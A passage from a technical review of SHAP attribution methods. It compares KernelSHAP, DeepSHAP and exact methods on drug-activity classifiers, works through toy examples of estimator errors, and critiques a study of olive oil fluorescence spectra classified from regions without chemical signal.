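Lamens and Bajorath trained four kinds of classifier on these fingerprints: a random forest, two support vector machines and an MLP. A support vector machine compares a new molecule with training molecules through a similarity formula called a kernel. One used the Tanimoto kernel, which divides the number of bits that are on in both molecules by the number that are on in at least one. The other used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which shrinks exponentially as the number of differing bits grows. The MLP had one hidden layer of 256 units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of all 2,048 bits, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with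 zero, an operation called ReLU.

They repeated the training on ten random splits per protein, each with 90% of the compounds for training and 10% for testing. For all four classifiers, median accuracy approached 100%, and the median Matthews correlation coefficient (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect predictions) was about 0.95. Weak models can cause attribution methods to disagree, but these models were too accurate for that to be the cause here.

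| Classifier | Method made for that classifier | General method |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | TreeSHAP (exact) | KernelSHAP |
| SVM, RBF kernel | SVERAD (exact) | KernelSHAP |
| SVM, Tanimoto kernel | SVETA (exact) | KernelSHAP |
| MLP | DeepSHAP (approximate) | KernelSHAP |

### How far the explanations agreed

On the random forests, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP attributions had a correlation of 0.97 over all bits. Lamens and Bajorath list only three other high correlations, all between KernelSHAP attributions for different models. These were 0.94 between the two support vector machines, and 0.76 and 0.74 between the MLP and each support vector machine. Their list of high correlations does not include DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP on the MLP, and they conclude that these two did not agree.

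So KernelSHAP's explanation of the MLP resembled its explanations of other models, but not DeepSHAP's explanation of the same MLP. The models may have learned similar things, and DeepSHAP may have described the MLP inaccurately. Or KernelSHAP may add its own pattern to every explanation it produces. The correlations alone are not enough to distinguish these possibilities.

The methods also spread predictions over different numbers of bits. Lamens and Bajorath ranked each compound's bits by the size of their attributions and counted how many it took to reach 90% of the total. KernelSHAP needed fewer than 20% of the bits, or about 400. For active compounds, DeepSHAP needed more than 30%, or over 600. TreeSHAP needed at most 10%, and the exact methods for support vector machines about 60%. A chemist who used KernelSHAP on the MLP would therefore describe a smaller set of fragments than one who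 used DeepSHAP. However, DeepSHAP also tended to make a few bits stand out more, followed by a long tail of small contributions.

Lamens and Bajorath tested which attributions were closer to the model's behaviour by flipping each bit of a compound and recording the change in the prediction. They call the correlation between these changes and the attributions "faithfulness". Faithfulness was fairly strong with every method for bits that were on in active compounds. For bits that were off in inactive compounds, it was generally low with the specialised methods and absent with KernelSHAP.

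A Shapley value can be correct and still score low here. Flipping one bit while keeping the others fixed measures only one of the many changes that the Shapley formula averages. If two fragments are each enough to make the network certain, removing only one changes nothing, but each should still get half the credit.

Their last test removed the lowest-ranked bits in stages and retrained the classifiers on the rest. Accuracy held up until about 2,000 of the 2,048 bits were removed, whereas removing random bits lowered it much sooner. About 50 top-ranked bits were enough for a moderately good model, and five to ten for a weak one. Rankings from KernelSHAP and the specialised methods worked about equally well.

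Both methods find bits that matter, so either can be used to list suspect features for a whole data set. This result is less helpful for a single compound, because the ranking pools attributions from every test compound and a retrained model can make up for a missing bit with a related one.

DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP can disagree about which parts of a single compound support a prediction. *Explainable artificial intelligence for molecular design in pharmaceutical research* (Lamens and Bajorath, 2026) shows two active compounds that an MLP classified correctly. In one, a ring carrying a fluorine weakly supports the prediction according to DeepSHAP and weakly opposes it according to KernelSHAP. In the other, the methods give opposite signs to an aminoisoxazole ring. Someone using these attributions to decide whether to keep that ring in the next version of the drug would reach opposite conclusions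 depending on the method.

*Comparative analysis of model-agnostic explanation methods in materials science* ran five methods on molecular fingerprints and also found that they ranked the features very differently.

### Why an MLP is harder than a forest

With 2,048 bits, an exact Shapley value involves 2^2048 subsets, a number with 617 digits, whether the model is a random forest or an MLP. For the forest, TreeSHAP can avoid listing these subsets because the prediction at the end of each branch depends only on the few bits tested along it. It calculates how much each branch contributes, then averages over the trees.

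An MLP has no such shortcut. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of all the bits before applying the ReLU, so whether the unit is active can depend on any of them. Calculating its average output over subsets requires knowing how often that sum exceeds a threshold, and following a short path through the model isn't enough to determine this.

Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that no efficient algorithm can compute Shapley values in the general case unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The problem remains hard for neural networks even when a single reference input replaces the background data. For single decision trees and for ensembles that average numerical outputs, marginal SHAP takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But conditional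 SHAP is hard even for one tree when the background is an ordinary data set, and marginal SHAP is hard for a forest that decides by majority vote, because a vote has a threshold too.

Having only one hidden layer does not make exact SHAP tractable for the MLP either. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) shows that, for networks whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1, computing exact SHAP stays hard when depth is fixed but becomes tractable when width is fixed. The result does not strictly cover an MLP with ordinary weights, but it suggests that the layer's width of 256 units is a bigger obstacle than a second or third layer would be.

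These theorems concern the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) group the subsets by which features they include and calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output for each group. They keep splitting a group until its limits meet, at which point they don't need to check its subsets individually. The limits can meet early because a ReLU network is made of linear pieces.

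On tabular data, the method found exact values for up to 25 features, taking about five minutes for the largest case. With 60 features, it bounded the values to within 10% of the network's output in 13 seconds but could not reach 1% within ten minutes. It also failed to produce tight bounds for three data sets with fewer than 60 features. But for an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, it found exact values in 34 seconds.

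A fingerprint of 2,048 bits still has far too many subsets to evaluate. Lamens and Bajorath describe a variant called MolSHAP, which gives a less detailed explanation by splitting a compound into a core and its attached groups and giving each group one value. Ten groups have only 1,024 subsets, few enough to evaluate all of them, but the researcher still has to decide what should replace a missing group.

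### How the two estimators go wrong

A single hidden unit is enough to show the errors. Let *a* and *b* be two bits, and let the unit compute ReLU(2*a* + *b* − 1). The molecule has both fragments (*a* = *b* = 1), and the reference has neither. The output is 0 for the reference, 1 with *a* alone, 0 with *b* alone and 2 with both. The exact Shapley values are

$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(2-0)\bigr]=1.5,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(2-1)\bigr]=0.5$$

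DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, compares the molecule only with the reference instead of trying all four combinations. The sum inside the ReLU rises by 3, from −1 to 2, while the output rises by 2. DeepLIFT's "rescale rule" treats the unit as a straight line with slope 2/3 between these points, so it credits *a* with 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and *b* with 1 × 2/3 = 0.67. The rule gives *b* too much because it does not account for *b* alone being unable to lift the sum above zero.

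In a full network, DeepSHAP multiplies such slopes from layer to layer, much as the chain rule of calculus multiplies derivatives. *Additive-feature-attribution methods* (2024), a review for researchers in fluid dynamics, describes the result as a linear approximation that assumes independent features. The calculation is fast and is exact for linear networks, but more computing time does not make it more accurate for nonlinear ones.

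KernelSHAP makes a different kind of error. It fits one number per feature so that the numbers of the known features add up, as nearly as possible, to the model's output for each subset. The fit gives a subset *S* the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where *d* is the number of features. Sarpong and Commey explain that two conditions hold exactly: the starting value must equal the output with nothing known, and all the attributions must add up to the full change. With every subset included, the fit returns the exact Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP draws a sample of subsets.

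In the example, the only subsets left to draw are *a* alone and *b* alone. If ten random draws produce *a* six times and *b* four times, the best fit is 1.4 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*. If they produce *a* four times and *b* six times, the best fit is 1.6 for *a* and 0.4 for *b*.

| Method | *a* | *b* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, six draws of *a* and four of *b* | 1.40 | 0.60 | 2 |
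| KernelSHAP, four draws of *a* and six of *b* | 1.60 | 0.40 | 2 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 2, so a researcher who checks that the attributions sum correctly will not detect either error.

DeepSHAP can reverse a feature's sign when a network has two ReLU units, though not within a single unit, because the slope it uses there is never negative. Suppose the network also subtracts 0.6 × ReLU(*b*) through a second unit. The exact value of fragment *b* is then 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, while DeepSHAP gives 0.67 − 0.6 = +0.07. Small errors within units can thus make a fragment that opposes activity appear to support it, as with the aminoisoxazole ring. The risk is greatest for features whose positive and negative effects nearly cancel. KernelSHAP can give a weak feature the wrong sign even within one unit if it draws too few subsets.

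Sampling is more of a problem with 2,048 bits than in the toy example, because there are about 2.1 million ways to choose just two known bits. The number of samples needed depends on the model. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that KernelSHAP is exact for a purely additive model once it has drawn enough different subsets to solve for all the unknowns, which takes at least 2,047 here. Interactions between bits cause the sampling error.

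For the general case, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives sample sizes at which the error begins to follow its regular large-sample behaviour. For *n* features, they grow as *n* log⁴*n* for KernelSHAP and *n* log²*n* for LeverageSHAP, a newer method that chooses subsets more efficiently. With natural logarithms and 2,048 bits, these are about 7 million and 120,000 subsets. The theory does not specify constant factors, and fewer samples may be enough, so the comparison between the methods is more informative than either number. The model must also run on every subset once for each background molecule.

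A single KernelSHAP run does not show how large its error is. Boetius and colleagues ran it 100 times on a mushroom data set, using the largest samples that fitted in memory. This took 346 seconds and still gave only approximate values, while their own method computed the exact values in 25 seconds.

Lamens and Bajorath suggest sampling and poor convergence as likely reasons for the disagreements in their study. Sampling alone seems unlikely to explain the disagreement for the MLP, because KernelSHAP's values for the random forests, which used the same 2,048 bits, had a correlation of 0.97 with the exact values. The MLP may contain more interactions than the forests and so need more samples. But DeepSHAP's approximate rule is at least as likely a cause, and deciding between the two would require better estimates for the same network.

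### Background molecules and shared bits

Even exact values depend on the background data. In the two-bit example, the reference had neither fragment. If half the background molecules already contain *b*, the exact values for the same network and molecule change from 1.5 and 0.5 to 1.75 and 0.25, because *a* accounts for the whole increase relative to those background molecules.

For drug activity, a background of random ChEMBL compounds helps explain why the network separates a molecule from molecules in general, while a background of close relatives helps explain why it scores the molecule above others in its series. With close relatives, the core they all share gets an attribution near zero, as humidity did with an all-July background. The random background is therefore better for testing whether the network merely recognises a series.

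Some implementations replace the background set with its average to save time. *On the interpretability of neural network decoders* (2025) describes this for DeepLIFT, using the mean of the training data as the reference. For a fingerprint, that reference is a molecule in which a nitro group is, say, 4% present. Averaging doesn't change the attributions for a linear model, but it generally does for a network with ReLU units.

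Marginal SHAP can create impossible fingerprints because ECFP4 patterns are nested. A molecule with a pattern two bonds wide must also contain the smaller pattern at its centre. When KernelSHAP takes the value for the larger pattern from the test compound and the value for the smaller one from a background molecule, the larger pattern can be on while the smaller one is off.

Mapping attributions from bits back to atoms can also mislead. There are far more possible substructures than fingerprint bits, so the program folds the list, and several unrelated substructures can share one bit. If a network learns that a bit indicates activity because of a sulfonamide, a test compound may switch on the same bit with an unrelated ring fragment. The heat map can then highlight the wrong chemistry even if the attribution to the bit is correct. Listing the substructures that switch on each top-ranked bit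 in the training data will reveal such cases.

A heat map also leaves out bits that are off, because the molecule has no atoms to colour for them. Lamens and Bajorath point out that an absent fragment can support or oppose a prediction too. A map may then look weak or confusing only because it omits much of the explanation.

### An earlier warning from random networks

Researchers had reason to distrust attributions for molecular networks before the 2025 comparison. *Using test-time augmentation to investigate explainable AI* (Hartog, Krüger and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on transformers that predicted mutagenicity from SMILES text. A molecule has many valid SMILES strings because the string can start at different atoms. An explanation based on chemistry should mark the same atoms whichever string the network is given.

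Hartog and colleagues wrote each molecule as a standard string and in up to ten random alternative forms. They matched the characters in each string to atoms and found that the attributions differed substantially between strings. Averaging over the strings made the attributions from different methods and networks more similar, but it did not shift more of the attribution onto known toxic groups.

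They then gave a network random weights. Its AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing, compared with 0.80 for the trained network. Yet its attributions varied between strings about as much as the trained network's, and about the same share fell on the toxic groups. For SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that share was around 20% in both networks. A researcher who saw only the trained network might have taken the 20% as a sign that it had learned something about toxicity.

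Khasanova and Tetko blamed weak models for this, but model weakness may explain less of it than the scores of 0.64 to 0.72 in the previous section suggest. Those scores match the accuracies of Hartog's pretrained networks. The same networks had higher AUROCs, from 0.69 to 0.80, which are mostly further from the proposed "cliff". Hartog and colleagues suspected that the attributions mostly reflected how the text divides into characters, regardless of what the network had learned.

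Fingerprints have a similar weakness. If the reference has all bits off, any bit that is also off in the molecule gets an attribution of exactly zero, whether or not the network has been trained. All of the attribution therefore falls on fragments the molecule contains. Any heat map will highlight some part of the molecule, and a chemist can often find a reason why that part might matter.

### Exact values can differ for good reasons

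Exact methods remove the estimation error, but different models can still give different explanations of the same data. Roth and Bajorath (2024), in *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations*, computed exact Shapley values for support vector machines with four kernels. The models were consistently accurate, but their explanations of the same compounds mostly differed.

The kernels show how this can happen. Mastropietro, Feldmann and Bajorath (2023), in *Calculation of exact Shapley values for explaining support vector machine models*, derived the formula for the RBF kernel, which they named SVERAD. The formula is fast to compute because it depends only on how many bits two molecules share and how many differ. All shared bits receive the same value, and so do all differing bits.

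Their worked example has two shared bits and two differing ones. With a width of 1, the kernel has a value of e⁻¹, or 0.37, and each shared bit receives 0.25 and each differing bit −0.07. The same calculation for the Tanimoto kernel, whose value is 2/4, gives 0.43 and −0.18. Differences between molecules therefore matter relatively more under the Tanimoto kernel. A support vector machine adds up many such comparisons with positive and negative weights, so the final rankings can differ greatly even though every Shapley value is exact.

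Siemers and Bajorath (2023), in *Differences in learning characteristics between support vector machine and random forest models*, found a similar difference between model types. They trained 5,040 classifiers to tell compounds active on one protein from compounds active on another. The random forests and support vector machines made nearly the same predictions, but exact Shapley values indicated that the forests made considerable use of absent fragments, while the support vector machines relied mostly on fragments that were present.

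Such differences may be real, because two models can reach the same answer by different calculations, and accurate explanations of them should then differ. Showing that one model does not rely on confounding features therefore does not show this for another, even if both have the same training data and accuracy.

Some of the differences, though, come from how the methods are defined. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP fill in unknown bits from background molecules, whereas SVERAD uses a different value function that leaves unknown bits out of the comparison and sets the kernel to zero when no bits are known. The attributions also explain different outputs, a probability for the forest and a distance from the decision boundary for the support vector machine. Mastropietro and colleagues found only limited correlation between SVERAD and KernelSHAP and took it as a reason to prefer exact values. But KernelSHAP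 could disagree with SVERAD even without sampling error, because the two estimate different quantities.

### Can an exact value mislead?

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argue in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can rank features wrongly. They start from a logical definition of importance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed, and irrelevant otherwise.

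Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, give a classifier that shows the problem clearly. It has three yes-or-no features and four classes, numbered 0 to 3. When *x*₁ = 1, the class is always 1. When *x*₁ = 0, the class is 3 if *x*₃ = 1, 2 if only *x*₂ = 1, and 0 if both are 0. Take the sample (1, 0, 0), which belongs to class 1. Knowing *x*₁ settles the matter, so *x*₂ and *x*₃ are irrelevant. With all eight inputs equally likely, the Shapley formula gives:

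| Feature | Relevant? | Value when the output is the class number | Value when the output is "class 1 or not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | Yes | −0.04 | 0.50 |
| *x*₂ | No | −0.17 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | No | −0.29 | 0 |

The Shapley values for the class number rank the only relevant feature last. The final column shows that this happens here because the calculation treats class labels as quantities, as if class 3 were three times class 1. The problem disappears when the values are computed only on whether the class stays the same. A classifier that reports the probability of activity avoids this particular problem.

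It doesn't avoid all of them. The earlier paper considers a rule with a yes-or-no output: if *x*₁ = 1, copy *x*₂, and if *x*₁ = 0, copy *x*₃. For the input (1, 0, 1), the rule copies *x*₂ and outputs 0. *x*₃ plays no part, but its Shapley value is 1/8. The values of *x*₁ and *x*₂ are −1/4 and −3/8, so at least the ranking by magnitude is right here. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that for any number of features, some yes-or-no function has at least one of the faults it describes. The proof doesn't establish how often a trained drug classifier behaves like such a function.

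Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, attribute the faults to the value function and keep the Shapley formula. They propose several replacement value functions, and a small change to the SHAP software that removes some of the faults with little extra computation. *The Explanation Game* (2025) uses a value function that depends only on whether the known features are sufficient for the prediction. If this function is 1 for sufficient sets and 0 for all others, *x*₁ and *x*₂ in the copying rule each receive 1/2 and *x*₃ receives zero. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) scores features from the smallest sufficient sets, without Shapley values.

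The better answer depends on what the researcher wants to know. Suppose *x*₃ in the copying rule were a trace of the solvent. It did not decide this sample, so zero is the right value for explaining this sample's classification. But the model uses the solvent whenever *x*₁ = 0, and someone looking for a confounder would want to know that. The ordinary value of 1/8 gives a hint of this. The sufficiency rule would reveal it only in samples where the solvent matters.

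Proving that a set of bits is sufficient also takes a lot of computation for an MLP. The proof must show that no setting of the remaining bits changes the prediction. This includes settings that match no molecule, and a single one of these that changes the prediction makes the set insufficient.

### What a researcher with an MLP can check

Lamens and Bajorath recommend computing attributions with both a general and a specialised method. For an MLP, that means using KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP to explain the same output with the same background molecules. If one method explains the probability and the other explains the score the network converts into that probability, their attributions will differ for reasons unrelated to either estimator.

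The next step is to repeat KernelSHAP with several random seeds to measure how much its attributions vary. If they differ from DeepSHAP's by no more than this spread, the sample of subsets is too small to tell the methods apart. If the difference remains as the sample grows and the spread shrinks, DeepSHAP's rule is probably the cause, because its error does not shrink with sampling. A heat map should not show a definite sign for a bit whose attribution changes sign from seed to seed.

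Retraining the network from different starting weights is also useful, because it tests whether equally accurate networks rely on the same bits. If one network uses a suspicious fragment and the next does not, the data contain a shortcut that networks sometimes learn, and both sets of attributions may be correct. Changing the background, for instance from random compounds to close relatives, shows which conclusions depend on that choice.

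The control with random weights follows from Hartog's experiment. The researcher keeps the fingerprint, the architecture and the background, replaces the trained weights with random ones, and recomputes the attributions, perhaps for twenty such networks. Because random networks often have much smaller outputs, the researcher then rescales each set of attributions to the same total. The measure that supported the chemical interpretation, such as the share of attribution on a known binding group, should be clearly higher for the trained network. If the trained network's score falls within the range of the random ones, the measure reflects the molecules and the method more than anything the network learned.

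A network that relies on a confounder can pass this control easily, because it learned the confounder in training. It can also give stable attributions across methods, seeds and backgrounds. Once a suspicious bit has passed all these checks, the researcher can look up which substructures switch it on, find pairs of real compounds that differ in little else, and compare the network's predictions with the measured activities.

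## Olive oil spectra: accuracy and attributions in wavelengths without chemical signal

Fluorescence spectra, unlike molecular fingerprints, include inputs that should hold no chemical signal. Every bit of a fingerprint records some piece of a molecule's structure, but a sample excited by a lamp fluoresces almost entirely at wavelengths longer than the lamp's. A classifier trained only on wavelengths shorter than the lamp's should therefore do no better than guessing.

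In *The infinite-dimensional nature of spectroscopy and why models succeed, fail, and mislead*, Michelucci and Venturini (2026) trained classifiers on a region of olive oil spectra without chemical signal. The classifiers identified more than 85% of the oils correctly, and SHAP values in the region were high. Michelucci and Venturini conclude that classifiers of spectra often succeed because a spectrum has so many wavelengths, rather than because the models have learned chemistry. The accuracy in the region without signal is a warning, but most of the other experiments don't support that conclusion as well as Michelucci and Venturini think.

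### The oils and the results

The oils came from a single harvest by one producer in Granada, who had sorted them into three grades (extra virgin, virgin and lampante, the lowest) under European rules that combine chemical tests, such as acidity, with tasting. *Exploration of Spanish Olive Oil Quality with a Miniaturized Low-Cost Fluorescence Sensor* (Venturini, Sperti and colleagues, 2021) describes the instrument. An LED shines 395 nm light into a vial of undiluted oil, and a small spectrometer at right angles to the beam records the light on 1,024 pixels. The instrument has no lenses or filters, and it blurs together wavelengths less than about 16 nm apart. Most of the chemical signal comes from chlorophyll and related pigments, with a strong peak near 678 nm and a weaker one near 720 nm.

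Michelucci and Venturini used the raw spectra without rescaling them, but removed the range from 380 to 420 nm, where LED light scattered by the oil produces a peak. The peak is clear in extra virgin and virgin oils but almost absent in lampante oils, which absorb more blue and ultraviolet light, so keeping it would have made lampante oils too easy to distinguish from the other two. They describe the region from 337 to 380 nm as containing only noise.

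They trained random forests of 100 trees on two tasks and tested them by leave-one-out validation, which trains on all samples but one, predicts the one left out, and repeats this for each sample.

| Input to the random forest | Extra virgin or lampante | Extra virgin or virgin |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the larger class) | 63% | 60% |
| Full spectrum | 90% | 80% |
| Full spectrum, pixels shuffled the same way for every oil | 82% | 81% |
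| Full spectrum, pixels shuffled differently for every spectrum | about 60% | about 60% |
| 15 to 20 pixels from the empty region | over 85% | over 85% |

For the last row, they drew between 2 and 35 pixels at random from the first 50 on the detector, repeating the draw 20 times for each number of pixels. Accuracy climbed steeply as they added pixels and was already high with 15 to 20.

### Why small differences in noise can separate classes

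Artificial spectra can illustrate how noise alone could be enough to tell two classes apart. Every pixel is independent noise with a mean of 0, and the standard deviation is 1.0 in the first class and 1.1 in the second. The best possible rule for a single pixel assigns large readings of either sign to the second class, but it is right only 52% of the time.

With *n* pixels, the best rule adds up the squares of the readings and compares the sum with a threshold:

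$$S=\sum_{j=1}^{n}x_j^2,\qquad T=\frac{n\,\ln(\sigma_2^2/\sigma_1^2)}{1/\sigma_1^2-1/\sigma_2^2}\approx 1.098\,n$$

Spectra with *S* above *T* go into the noisier class. (Michelucci and Venturini print the two terms of the denominator in the opposite order, which would make the threshold negative.) The sum has an average of *nσ*² and a standard deviation of *σ*²√(2*n*), which gives:

| Pixels | Sum in the first class | Sum in the second class | Threshold | Accuracy |
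|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 ± 10 | 60.5 ± 12.1 | 54.9 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 ± 45 | 1,210 ± 54 | 1,098 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 ± 100 | 6,050 ± 121 | 5,492 | nearly 100% |

The distance between the two averages grows in proportion to the number of pixels, while the spread around each average grows only with the square root of that number. The sums overlap heavily at 50 pixels and hardly at all at 5,000, even though the individual pixels are no more informative.

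Michelucci and Venturini connect this to a theorem that Feldman and Hájek proved independently in 1958. In infinitely many dimensions, two Gaussian distributions are either perfectly separable or overlap so completely that no observation can rule one of them out. Perfect separation requires the difference between the classes to keep accumulating as pixels are added, so Michelucci and Venturini go too far when they conclude that even the smallest difference is enough. If the second class is shifted by 0.1 standard deviations at each of 1,000 independent pixels, the best possible accuracy is 94%. If the shift affects only one pixel, the best possible accuracy stays at 52% however many other pixels the detector has.

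When Michelucci and Venturini repeated a noise simulation with a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring pixels, accuracy still rose with the number of pixels, but more slowly. The olive oil instrument blurs light over 16 nm, or about 35 pixels, so its 1,024 pixels provide around 30 separate readings of the light. Only the electronic noise can vary independently from one pixel to the next.

This suggests a simpler explanation for the experiment with 15 to 20 pixels, one that doesn't require exotic geometry. The first 50 pixels span 22 nm, little more than the width of the blur, so they probably all measure nearly the same background level, each with its own electronic noise. If that level differs slightly between the grades, averaging 20 pixels reveals the difference much better than using two.

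One of their simulations works similarly. They generated spectra with a single peak, drawn from the same distribution for both classes, and four types of classifier scored between 50% and 54%, near chance as expected. They then added noise with an average of 0 in one class and 0.01 in the other, and the accuracy of random forests approached 100% with only tens of points. The offset equals the standard deviation of the noise, though it is tiny compared with the peak's height of 1. Averaging over 25 points reduces the noise's standard deviation to a fifth of the offset.

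The mathematics explains how a small difference in noise can become a large difference in accuracy, but not why the noise differs between grades. A detector's electronics don't respond to an oil's grade, so if the background varies with grade, something else must connect them, such as the order of the measurements or light from the oil reaching those pixels.

### What the two shuffles can show

Michelucci and Venturini shuffled the pixels of every spectrum into the same new order. Since a scrambled spectrum has no peaks, they took the remaining accuracies of 82% and 81% as proof that the forest does not use the spectra in any chemical sense.

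This doesn't follow, because a random forest ignores the order of its inputs. Each branch of a tree compares one pixel with a threshold. The shuffle might move the 678 nm reading to column 31, but it does so for every oil, so a tree can branch on it just as well there. A forest would therefore keep its accuracy whether it relied only on chlorophyll or only on noise. The drop from 90% to 82% on the first task amounts to one or two oils, and it most likely comes from the random choices made in training.

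The same is true of logistic regression and an MLP, which do not use the order of the pixels. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels, so shuffling them would show whether the network uses the shape of the spectrum. The shuffle would still not separate chemistry from artefacts, because scattered lamp light also has a spectral shape.

In the other experiment, the values in each spectrum were shuffled into a different random order, and accuracy fell to chance. Michelucci and Venturini read the contrast between the two shuffles as definitive proof that high accuracy comes mainly from correlations among non-chemical artefacts. But this shuffle also destroys chemical information. Column 31 can hold the chlorophyll reading for one oil and a dark pixel for the next, so a forest that relied only on chlorophyll would also fail.

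The result counts against the simplest version of their explanation. In the example with standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.1, shuffling each spectrum separately wouldn't affect accuracy, because the sum of squares doesn't depend on the order and every pixel has the same distribution. The forest's failure on the olive oils after shuffling suggests that it had been using readings at particular positions. Those readings could reflect fluorescence peaks, stray light or a fixed pattern in the detector.

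A different shuffle would come closer to answering their question. A researcher could take the forest trained on full spectra, exchange the 337–380 nm segment among the held-out oils, leave the rest of each spectrum unchanged and rerun the predictions. A clear fall in accuracy would show that the forest relies on the segment. If accuracy held up, the forest would not need the segment, though it might still use it alongside other wavelengths that carry the same information.

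### What the SHAP maps compare

Michelucci and Venturini divided the spectrum into windows of 20, 50, 200 or 400 pixels, trained a separate random forest on each window, and averaged the absolute SHAP values from TreeSHAP. With 400-pixel windows, the region they call noise (pixels 0–400) scored about as high as the fluorescence peaks (pixels 600–800), or higher. They conclude that "the model" uses the background as a main source of information.

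These maps combine attributions from separate forests, each trained on a different window of the spectrum. The forest with high attributions at the short wavelengths was trained without the fluorescence peaks, so its predictions could only depend on the wavelengths in its own window. Because of the efficiency property, the attributions have a sizeable total for any forest that makes confident predictions, whether its window contains chlorophyll or background. The maps therefore mostly show how confident each forest was, and they cannot show how attributions would be distributed in a forest trained on the whole spectrum.

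The forest's confidence may not reflect real information. The paper doesn't specify whether the SHAP values come from training or held-out samples, which makes a large difference for random forests. Each tree normally trains on a random draw that includes any given training sample about 63% of the time. Fully grown trees reproduce the labels of the samples they were trained on, even if those labels are random. With two equally common classes and random labels, the forest would give a training sample's own label a probability of roughly 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.5, or 0.82. SHAP would have to distribute the excess over the average of 0.5, about 0.32, among pixels that contain no useful information.

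In the map with the widest windows, only two full windows of 400 pixels fit side by side on the 1,024-pixel detector, so the comparison between background and peaks uses just two forests per task. The accuracy "plateau" that Michelucci and Venturini report across the whole detector at this width is based on the same two windows, plus at most a shorter one covering the remaining pixels.

The direct experiment would be to compute SHAP values on held-out oils for the forest trained on the full spectrum. These values would describe the right model, but they would spread the credit for a broad peak over many neighbouring wavelengths, so a low value at each wavelength would not mean that the peak was unimportant.

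### How empty is the empty region?

The high-scoring window isn't empty by Michelucci and Venturini's own description of the spectrum. Venturini, Sperti and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset of Fluorescence Spectra and Chemical Parameters of Olive Oils*, published the formula that converts a pixel number *i* into a wavelength in nanometres:

$$\lambda(i)=337.92+0.44708\,i+3.551\times10^{-5}\,i^2-8.386\times10^{-9}\,i^3$$

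| Pixels | Wavelengths | Contents according to Michelucci and Venturini |
|---|---|---|
| 0–93 | 338–380 nm | Noise only |
| 94–181 | 380–420 nm | Scattered LED light (removed) |
| 182–400 | 420–522 nm | Weak fluorescence, mainly from oxidation products |
| 600–800 | 617–714 nm | Mostly strong fluorescence from chlorophyll |

Only 94 of the first 400 pixels belong to the region without chemical signal. If Michelucci and Venturini renumbered the pixels after cutting out the LED's wavelengths, the 400-pixel window extends even further, to 564 nm. Oxidation lowers an oil's grade, so fluorescence from oxidation products would be a signal that a chemist wants the model to use. There may not be much of it. The 2021 paper found no significant fluorescence below 650 nm, because oxidation products absorb light at shorter wavelengths than the LED emits. Still, the window mixes noise, weak fluorescence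 and perhaps leftover LED light, so it can't serve as a control without chemical signal.

The experiment with randomly drawn pixels is more convincing because the first 50 pixels end at 360 nm, well inside the noise region. The first four 20-pixel windows and the first 50-pixel window also end well inside that region. Michelucci and Venturini report accuracies of about 70 to 80% for narrow windows in the first 400 pixels.

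A region without fluorescence can still receive light from the LED. With a bell-shaped blur of 16 nm, even a perfectly sharp line at 395 nm would have about 9% of its peak height at 380 nm, and an LED's emission is broader than a line. The blur alone contributes almost nothing by 360 nm, but light can also reflect inside a small spectrometer and land on the wrong pixels. Michelucci and Venturini see stray LED light in the correlations between wavelengths and warn that it can separate classes by itself.

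Stray light complicates the interpretation because its strength may depend on the oil. Lampante oils absorb more of the LED's light, so they probably send less of it towards the detector. A forest that separates extra virgin from lampante oils at 350 nm, where there is no chemical signal, could therefore be using a real optical property of the oil rather than noise. This property would not be fluorescence, and the separation might not carry over to a better-shielded instrument. The explanation works less well for extra virgin and virgin oils, which both show a clear scattering peak.

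The detector's dark signal, the counts it records without any light, is another candidate. The raw spectra include it, and the example printed in the 2023 data paper starts at nearly 1,500 counts. Dark signals drift with temperature. According to the 2021 paper, the team made all the measurements in one day, under ambient conditions, but the paper doesn't give their order. In label order, the oils are partly grouped by grade: D03 to D08 are all virgin, the seven samples from D19 to D47 are all extra virgin, and the four from D49 to D53 are all lampante. If the team measured them in that order, a slow drift would have correlated with grade, and the time of day would be a confounder. The papers don't contain enough information to tell whether this happened.

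### How many oils are there?

Michelucci and Venturini write that they used 24 oil samples, but the numbers they give for the three grades (12, 8 and 7) add up to 27. The public data set has 24, divided into 10, 8 and 6. Their baselines of 63% and 60% match 12 out of 19 and 12 out of 20, so the experiments probably used all 27.

The three extra samples may be second vials of listed oils. According to the 2021 paper, the team filled two vials from the same bottle for a few of the oils. If both vials are in the data, leaving one out still keeps the other in the training set, and the forest can classify the left-out vial correctly from features specific to that bottle. Some of the 24 listed oils are also very similar. D45, D46 and D47, all extra virgin, have acidities of 0.17 or 0.18% and peroxide values between 4.9 and 5.2.

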